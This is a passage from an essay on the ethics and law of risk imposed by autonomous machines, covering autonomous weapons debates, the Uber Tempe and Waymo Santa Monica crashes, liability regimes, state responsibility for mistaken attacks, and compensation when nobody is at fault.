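Fewer people die under policy F than under E, but F is objectionable because it makes a million people less safe to protect the rest. Under G, everyone is safer than before, but some gain more than others. Simpson and Müller think that good autonomous weapons would resemble G, with the attacker's soldiers in the group that faces no risk and enemy civilians in the other. H would be fairer, but it is not available with this technology.

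They therefore set two conditions. Let r₁ be the risk that an all-human force would unjustly kill a civilian, and r₂ the same risk for a force that includes autonomous weapons. Then r₂ must be lower than r₁ and as low as technology allows. They expect some weapons to meet both conditions, especially in the air, under water, or against armoured vehicles with distinctive shapes and heat signatures.

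This is a strong argument if the war will go ahead anyway. A civilian who could choose which force would fight near her home would have every reason to choose the one less likely to kill her. But r₂ has to be lower for each group of civilians, not only on average. Suppose human soldiers would mistakenly kill 100 of a region's 100,000 civilians, with the risk spread evenly. An autonomous force would kill only 50, but 40 of them would be among 5,000 herders whose long sticks look like rifles. The herders' risk would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 125, so this is policy F, not policy G.

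Tests of individual attacks can also mislead us about r₂. If autonomous weapons make half as many mistakes per attack, but their low cost leads the army to attack three times as often, the risk to civilians rises by half. Simpson and Müller's conditions rightly apply to the total risk, but a manufacturer can easily measure only the rate of mistakes per attack.

The choice of baseline is more troubling. Simpson and Müller compare the weapons to a dam that might collapse but makes the villagers below it safer from natural floods. In war, however, the attacking army creates the danger that the weapons reduce. A burglar who swaps his shotgun for a less deadly weapon makes his victims safer, but this does not justify the burglary. Similarly, a lower r₂ resolves a complaint about the choice of weapon but does not settle whether the army should be attacking at all. Simpson and Müller accept that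 their conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

### The person killed by mistake

Suppose an autonomous weapon kills a herder because it mistakes his stick for a rifle. The army truthfully tells his family that human soldiers would have killed twice as many civilians. If the weapon also put the herder himself at less risk than soldiers would have, he could have accepted this in advance as a reason to use it, but that reason does not explain why the army was entitled to kill him.

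The distinction between infringing and violating a right does not fill this gap so easily. In the trolley case, infringing the workman's right is justified because killing him saves five people. The herder was no threat, so killing him saved nobody. Judged by the facts, the killing was unjustified and violated his right. Only the evidence could have justified it. Simpson and Müller's claim that some mistaken killings merely infringe rights therefore depends on an evidence-relative view of justification.

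Even on the evidence-relative view, firing at the man has to be justified by evidence about him and about what was at stake, not by the weapon's good record. If the chance that he was a fighter was only 60%, and little depended on the attack, the attack was wrong however few civilians the fleet killed that year. The overall record can justify deploying the weapon, but as with cars, that decision and the individual act need separate tests.

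### Respect for the people attacked

Simpson and Müller wrote mainly in reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow. In 2007 he argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's war crimes, because its designers and commander could not control what it did and nobody can punish a machine. Simpson and Müller answer that adults who arm child soldiers are responsible for what the children do, and that people who deploy a weapon of limited competence are likewise responsible for what it does.

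Sparrow's other objection would apply even to a weapon that never misidentified anyone. It builds on Thomas Nagel's view that hostility towards a person must be directed at him as a subject, and must express an attitude to him that he could recognise. Nagel used this idea mainly to explain whom soldiers may attack, and Sparrow extends it to the means of killing. A soldier who aims at a man can at least see him as a person, and may lower her rifle because of something she notices in him. When a weapon fires on a man because he matches its target profile, perhaps no human being has considered him at all.

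Simpson and Müller reply that convention largely determines what counts as disrespect. Artillery crews kill people they never see, but few people now think artillery is disrespectful in itself. They expect attitudes to robots to change too, as attitudes to self-service tills did.

Artillery is a serious problem for Sparrow, because a rule that required someone to consider each victim individually would condemn much of ordinary warfare. His defenders can say that an officer decided to shell this position now, whereas nobody decides when or where a searching weapon will strike. The prediction about changing attitudes is less convincing, because people have grown used to many degrading practices without making them any more respectful. The objection probably cannot support a ban on every autonomous weapon, but it gives a reason to treat those that target people more strictly than those that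 target radars or missiles. That distinction is imperfect, since radars often have crews.

### Whether weapons need a stricter standard than cars

The law at first seems much more lenient towards weapons. If 80% certainty were enough, as in Vestner's example, a weapon could fire at a person who had a 20% chance of being a civilian. That is 200 times the risk a car may take with a shape in the road under a 0.1% threshold.

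Much of this difference comes from the stakes, since braking for the shape causes a five-second delay, while holding fire may lead to deaths. To compare the standards fairly, we should ask how much risk each machine may take when the same number of lives depends on it. There are several reasons to allow the weapon less risk.

One difference between an autonomous weapon and a car is that the weapon's harm is intentional. The people who deploy it mean it to kill whoever it selects, and most people who believe in constraints think intentional killing is harder to justify than accidental killing. If an intentional killing counts ten times as much as an accidental one, the weapon may impose only a tenth of the risk that a car may impose for the same benefit.

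Civilians also gain much less from the practice than pedestrians gain from traffic. Simpson and Müller illustrate this objection with the world of *The Wind in the Willows*, imagining that only toads have cars. The other animals, who always walk, bear the risk while the toads get the benefit. Simpson and Müller reply that civilians do benefit if the new weapons are less likely to kill them. But this benefit is only a reduction in the danger they face from the same army.

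The third, practical reason is that an enemy will use camouflage, decoys and human shields as soon as it learns how a weapon recognises its targets, whereas pedestrians don't try to fool a car's cameras. Last year's test results may therefore be a poor guide to this year's errors, so the threshold needs a larger margin. A weapon can also usually hold fire, while a car at speed has to do something. Exceptions include a ship's defences against an incoming missile, where delay could kill the crew and there may be no civilians nearby.

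The main argument against a stricter standard is that it could lead an army to send soldiers who make more mistakes instead. This is a good reason not to demand perfection from a weapon that would make every group of civilians safer than the realistic alternative would, but it doesn't justify letting the weapon attack on weaker evidence than its sensors could obtain. A stricter standard for weapons is therefore justified when the benefits at stake are equal, even though a weapon that could save 20 lives may sometimes take a greater risk than a car that could save five seconds.

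### Where the international rules stand

States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. In November 2026, as A News reported, the treaty's review conference gave a group of government experts two years to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, so a binding treaty remains possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026.

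The ICRC regretted that the conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty at once. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with limits on the rest. It also pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly resolution the month before.

According to Sari, the June 2026 version of the experts' working draft covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention, but excludes those sent against a specific target that people have chosen. It requires users to comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and to keep a level of human judgement and control that suits the context. It also calls for the weapons' critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Sari finds little guidance in it on how to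 verify a target, and none of the provisions Sari describes sets a permissible error rate or a level of doubt that should stop an attack.

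## Judging a system after someone is harmed

No threshold, proof or test rules out every mistake, so eventually somebody has to judge a machine that has hurt a person. Reviewers are more likely to decide correctly whose fault it was if they ask other questions first, in roughly this order.

1. What happened?
2. What did the machine register, and when?
3. What did its sensor data support at each moment?
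4. What did the people who built and ran it know, and what could they easily have found out?
5. Was anyone wronged, who was at fault, what should the victim receive, and what has to change?

The last line contains four decisions, and reviewers should make them separately. A machine can breach someone's right even when nobody was at fault, and a design may need changing even if everyone who worked on it was careful. Reviewers who start with fault can also easily stop at the last person who could have prevented the harm.

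### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour (71 km/h), and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence.

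| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Still, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Still, partly in the car's lane |
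| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors followed the pedestrian for more than five seconds. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving sideways. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake hard for no reason. After that second, the braking that Uber allowed could not prevent the collision, and Uber had not programmed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

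The discarded positions probably mattered more than the suppressed braking, shocking as that was. On a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 50 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle. The car could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. When the software detected the emergency, about 22 metres remained, and braking at once within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 miles an hour. A competently made system would have reacted earlier, because it could have worked out that the object was moving into the car's lane without classifying it as a person, a bicycle or a vehicle.

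Two simulations also suggest that the crash was avoidable. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated that system with 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber's revised software avoided her in a simulation too, but Uber's engineers had revised it knowing what went wrong. Volvo's result is better evidence of what was possible that night, because its system was already in the car.

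Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and their training included motorised dummies that moved out in front of the car. So the company relied on the operator to deal with pedestrians it knew would appear and its software could not handle. Yet in the autumn of 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its infrequent checks of video recordings had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

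The woman was wronged whether we judge by the facts or by the evidence. She was crossing illegally, and blood tests found drugs that can impair judgement, but neither makes a person liable to be killed. Arizona law required her to yield to traffic, but it also required drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board does not assign legal fault, and American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

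Ramírez Abarca distinguishes active responsibility, which comes from bringing something about, from passive responsibility, which comes from letting it happen when one could have prevented it. The operator let the crash happen. Uber both built the software that failed and relied on one easily distracted person to cover a known gap. Its share of the fault therefore seems at least as large as hers, although prosecutors did not charge the company and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

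The company settled with members of the victim's family soon after the crash. Both the company and the city of Tempe could make changes without waiting for a decision about who was to blame. The company changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions, to expect people to cross anywhere, and to brake at once in an emergency. It also left Volvo's braking system on and put two people in each car again. The city removed a decorative brick path that had looked like a walkway leading to the place where the victim crossed.

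### The child in Santa Monica

The second case is harder because the public evidence is incomplete. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries.

Early accounts differ about how the girl came to be in the road. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the US road-safety regulator's investigation, describes a child running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, describes a queue of five cars at a stop sign, where the girl got out of the last car and ran between it and the SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling the other way at 17 miles an hour. The speed limit there was 25, but a 15-mile-an-hour zone had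 ended about 40 feet earlier.

Information about what the car registered comes mainly from its maker, Waymo. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 miles an hour before touching her. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* gives 6 miles an hour, but it is a third-party copy of Waymo's own report to the regulator.

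### Comparison with a model driver

Waymo added that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 miles an hour. Engineers make such a comparison by simulating a driver in the same conflict and calculating when the driver would react and how much the car would slow down. If Waymo's figures are right, the benefit is large, because impact energy rises with the square of speed. A collision at 14 miles an hour has more than five times the energy of one at 6.

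The comparison leaves out what a careful driver would have done before the child appeared. The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a child stepping out between cars is ordinary when parents are dropping children off, so a competent driver would already have adjusted for it. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that such a driver might even have taken another route. He also pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

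By Waymo's own numbers, a slightly lower approach speed could have prevented the collision. Braking from 17 to 6 miles an hour removes as much energy as stopping completely from about 16. If the car had stayed at 15 for another 40 feet and then braked equally hard over the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching the girl. This is a rough estimate, because the published speeds are approximate and a slower car would have met her at a different point in her run. But a comparison that starts both drivers at 17 miles an hour can't show whether 17 was too fast.

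In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, the Reference Driver (ReD). Its older model, NIEON, mainly estimates when an attentive person would react. ReD also simulates how the driver updates her beliefs and chooses between braking and swerving, and Waymo says it can represent a driver who anticipates danger and avoids the conflict altogether. The underlying research is in Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Four of the seven authors work for Waymo, but the company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can test it.

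Engineers could answer Koopman's objection by letting a model like this set its own speed from well before the school. The model would still show only what a good human driver would do, which may be too low a standard for a car with better sensors.

In the Santa Monica case, the available evidence included the time of day, the school and the line of stopped cars, which together made a child much more likely than usual to run out, even though the car could not yet detect one. Waymo also had reasons to take special care around children. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, federal records showed one earlier contact between a Waymo and a child. The company had also recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

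By the evidence-relative standard, whether the girl was wronged therefore depends on whether 17 miles an hour was too fast for that street at that moment, which the car's quick reaction does not settle. NHTSA is investigating nearly the same question, whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". To answer it, reviewers need the video, the software's rules for school drop-off hours, and any estimate the software made of the chance that someone was hidden behind the cars.

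The school-bus recall also shows why a redesign needs its own review. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* explains that the regulator wants to know whether the fix worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the new software was fully in place. A fix that worked should have left few incidents to report, but the later incidents alone do not prove the fix useless, since nearly a year had passed and better reporting could also raise the count.

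### Where the law starts

Different branches of law start at different points in the review. Negligence starts from conduct. The victim has to show that somebody took less care than a reasonable person would have taken, given what that person could have known, and that this caused the harm. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant was negligent if he failed to take a precaution whose burden, B, was less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size:

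B < P × L

This standard is evidence-relative and resembles the rule that gives each breach a finite weight. Applying it to the Tempe case means checking whether a second operator would have cost less than the expected harm she would have prevented.

Strict liability makes a defendant pay without proof that he was careless. In its purest form, liability follows from the harm itself. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 comes close to this. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate anyone injured. Victims need not prove carelessness or a software defect, although they may receive less if they were partly to blame. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

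Product liability requires a defect. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and how it may change through learning after its release. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists or appears later.

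Under the Directive, a manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered, either when the product went on sale or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer's own ignorance is no defence if science could have revealed the defect. A company that keeps updating a car's software keeps control of it, so it can't rely only on what was discoverable on the day of sale. Member states may withdraw this defence in certain cases.

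The defence would fail for the taxi that killed a man in a dark raincoat, because the manufacturer's own tests had shown that the classifier often mistook people for bags on wet nights. The man's family might struggle to prove this without access to the company's records. But under the Directive, if a court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence and it does not, the court must presume that the product was defective.

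The other test case is a carefully built car that kills someone after its software correctly estimated the risk at one in a billion. The regimes would probably treat the two deaths as follows.

| Regime | Starts from | Man in the raincoat | One-in-a-billion death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Conduct | Manufacturer pays | Nobody pays |
| EU product liability | Defect | Manufacturer pays | Probably nobody pays |
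| British Act of 2018 | Harm | Insurer pays | Insurer pays |

The Directive probably leaves the second family without a claim even without the defence, because people are not entitled to expect a car that never makes a mistake. Lawyers call product liability strict, but both its test and its defence depend partly on what people could reasonably expect or discover.

### When a state attacks civilians by mistake

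After a mistaken attack in war, the claim is often against a state. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines a military base with a weapon system that identifies people as threats if they are armed, come close and ignore warnings. One night, villagers flee towards the base from enemy fighters, carrying machetes to protect themselves, and do not respond to the warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they confirm that the group looks hostile, and he authorises the system to fire. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without this check.

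A state is responsible if an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is easy here because a commander is an organ of the state, and nobody has to prove that he was culpable. It is harder to decide whether there was a breach. Some lawyers hold that killing civilians in a direct attack breaches the principle of distinction whatever the attacker believed. Others hold that the principle forbids *directing* an attack at civilians, which implies some intent, so an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach it. Pacholska finds modest support for the second reading in a 2005 decision by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission and in the positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States.

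On that reading, the state breached no obligation in the first version, provided the commander could have done nothing more to verify the target. It breached one in the second, because he used a weapon that fired without a check that was feasible. The villagers die in both versions, but there are legal grounds for reparation only in the second.

States often make *ex gratia* payments after such attacks, paying without admitting responsibility. Some scholars take this as evidence that states do not regard reasonable mistakes as violations. Pacholska rejects the argument because states pay on the same basis for obvious violations. The practice also leaves families unable to tell whether the army is admitting a wrong or expressing sympathy.

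Pacholska proposes that the law could treat a fully autonomous weapon as an agent of the state without making it a moral agent. The state would then be responsible for the weapon's wrongful conduct even if the commander had used it under the conditions for which the army had tested it. This sensibly separates fault from reparation, because a court could hold the state responsible without blaming a careful officer. But it solves only the problem of attribution. If a reasonable mistake by a human is not a breach, lawyers would still have to decide what counts as a reasonable mistake by a machine.

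### How people judge machines

Several experiments suggest that people judge machines by more than the information the machines had. For *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo and colleagues gave Americans dozens of short scenarios. Some participants read that a person had acted, and others read that a machine had done the same thing. The researchers concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

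Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, studied risk in two experiments with 1,638 participants. A self-driving car had to either brake in its lane or swerve, and it might hit someone either way. When participants knew the probabilities, their judgements varied considerably with them, but many preferred staying in the lane even when this did not minimise the expected harm. In the second experiment, participants learned that the car had hit someone. This changed their opinion of swerving more than their opinion of staying in the lane.

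Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, studied how people assign blame for fatal accidents in cars under the shared control of a person and a machine. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both did, participants blamed the person more than the machine. The public treatment of the Tempe operator fits this pattern, which is a reason for reviewers to examine the company before they reach a verdict on her.

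These studies asked people about imaginary cases, so they show what people think, not what they should think. If people do judge machines more by outcomes, they may be recognising that a machine has no intentions worth examining. But its designers do have such intentions, and a reviewer who judges the designers by the outcome alone treats them unfairly.

### Setting the standard before the event

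Two related errors can distort a review. Outcome bias is judging a decision to be worse because it turned out badly, even though the decision-maker would have had the same information if it had turned out well. Hindsight bias is overestimating how likely the outcome seemed beforehand. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975 with a description of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who were not told the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%. Readers who were told that the British had won, and asked what they would have estimated without knowing this, gave an average of 57%.

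Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgements of negligence. When asked whether a city should pay for a precaution against floods, 24% of one group of participants said it should. Others learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed. Although they had the same evidence about the risk, 57% found the city negligent. A manufacturer that meets a reasonable standard could therefore face a much stricter one after a death.

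Reviewers should give the outcome some weight, because it is evidence about the risk. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that their software kills one person per billion encounters, and think there is a 10% chance that the rate is one per million. If the fleet causes a death within its first ten million encounters, the probability of the higher rate rises from 10% to about 92%. The engineers should then stop the cars and look for the error, but the death does not show that they were wrong to be 90% sure beforehand.

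Setting the standard before an accident helps reviewers judge the system afterwards. A manufacturer can record its risk thresholds, the evidence behind them, the dangers it knows about and its reasons for accepting those dangers. It can also specify which sensor readings and internal estimates each car must store. After an accident, a reviewer can compare what people did with what they had committed to do. This protects careful engineers from being blamed for what became clear only afterwards, and it prevents careless ones from inventing a lenient standard later. The manufacturer could still set a low standard from the start, so someone outside the company has to approve it in advance.

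Reviewers can also keep the outcome hidden while the system is being judged. An investigator could cut the recording a second before impact, mix it with recordings of similar moments in which nobody was hurt, and ask experienced drivers or engineers what the car should do next. If they would slow down in most of the recordings, the car should probably have slowed down too. If they see no reason to slow down, any later certainty that the danger was obvious is probably hindsight.

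### What a victim should receive when nobody was at fault

In the one-in-a-billion case, even the best possible review would find no one to blame. The victim's family has still lost someone, and the absence of wrongdoing is a poor reason to leave them without help. Even someone who denies that the victim was wronged can support the family's claim to compensation. The passengers and the company benefit from a practice that they know will kill a few people, so it is unfair for those few to bear the losses alone.

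Contractualists who judge a policy by people's prospects can also use this argument to support compensation. A pedestrian who could set the terms on which cars may endanger her would include insurance. Her prospects then justify the practice only if the insurance pays out.

Such insurance need not cost much. The fleet with ten expected deaths a year makes 20 million trips, so paying each family €2 million would cost €20 million, or €1 a trip. Since 1974, New Zealand has run a more general scheme that covers people injured in accidents regardless of fault and bars most lawsuits for compensation. Such a scheme could make manufacturers less careful if they all paid the same. Charging each manufacturer according to the harm its vehicles cause would reduce that danger.

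A victim can reasonably ask for more than money. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently from any bystander, and we would think less of him if he did not. A car can't feel this, but the people who released it can acknowledge that their product did the harm without pretending to have been negligent. They can also tell the family what they have changed and explain what happened, which requires sharing the recordings. Waymo's claim that a human driver would have hit the girl harder may well be true, but it doesn't address what she can reasonably ask for.

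A civilian killed by a reasonable mistake in war has an even stronger claim to repair, because she gained nothing from the practice that killed her. The state that fired on the villagers should compensate their families and explain why it happened, without first requiring them to prove that the commander was careless.
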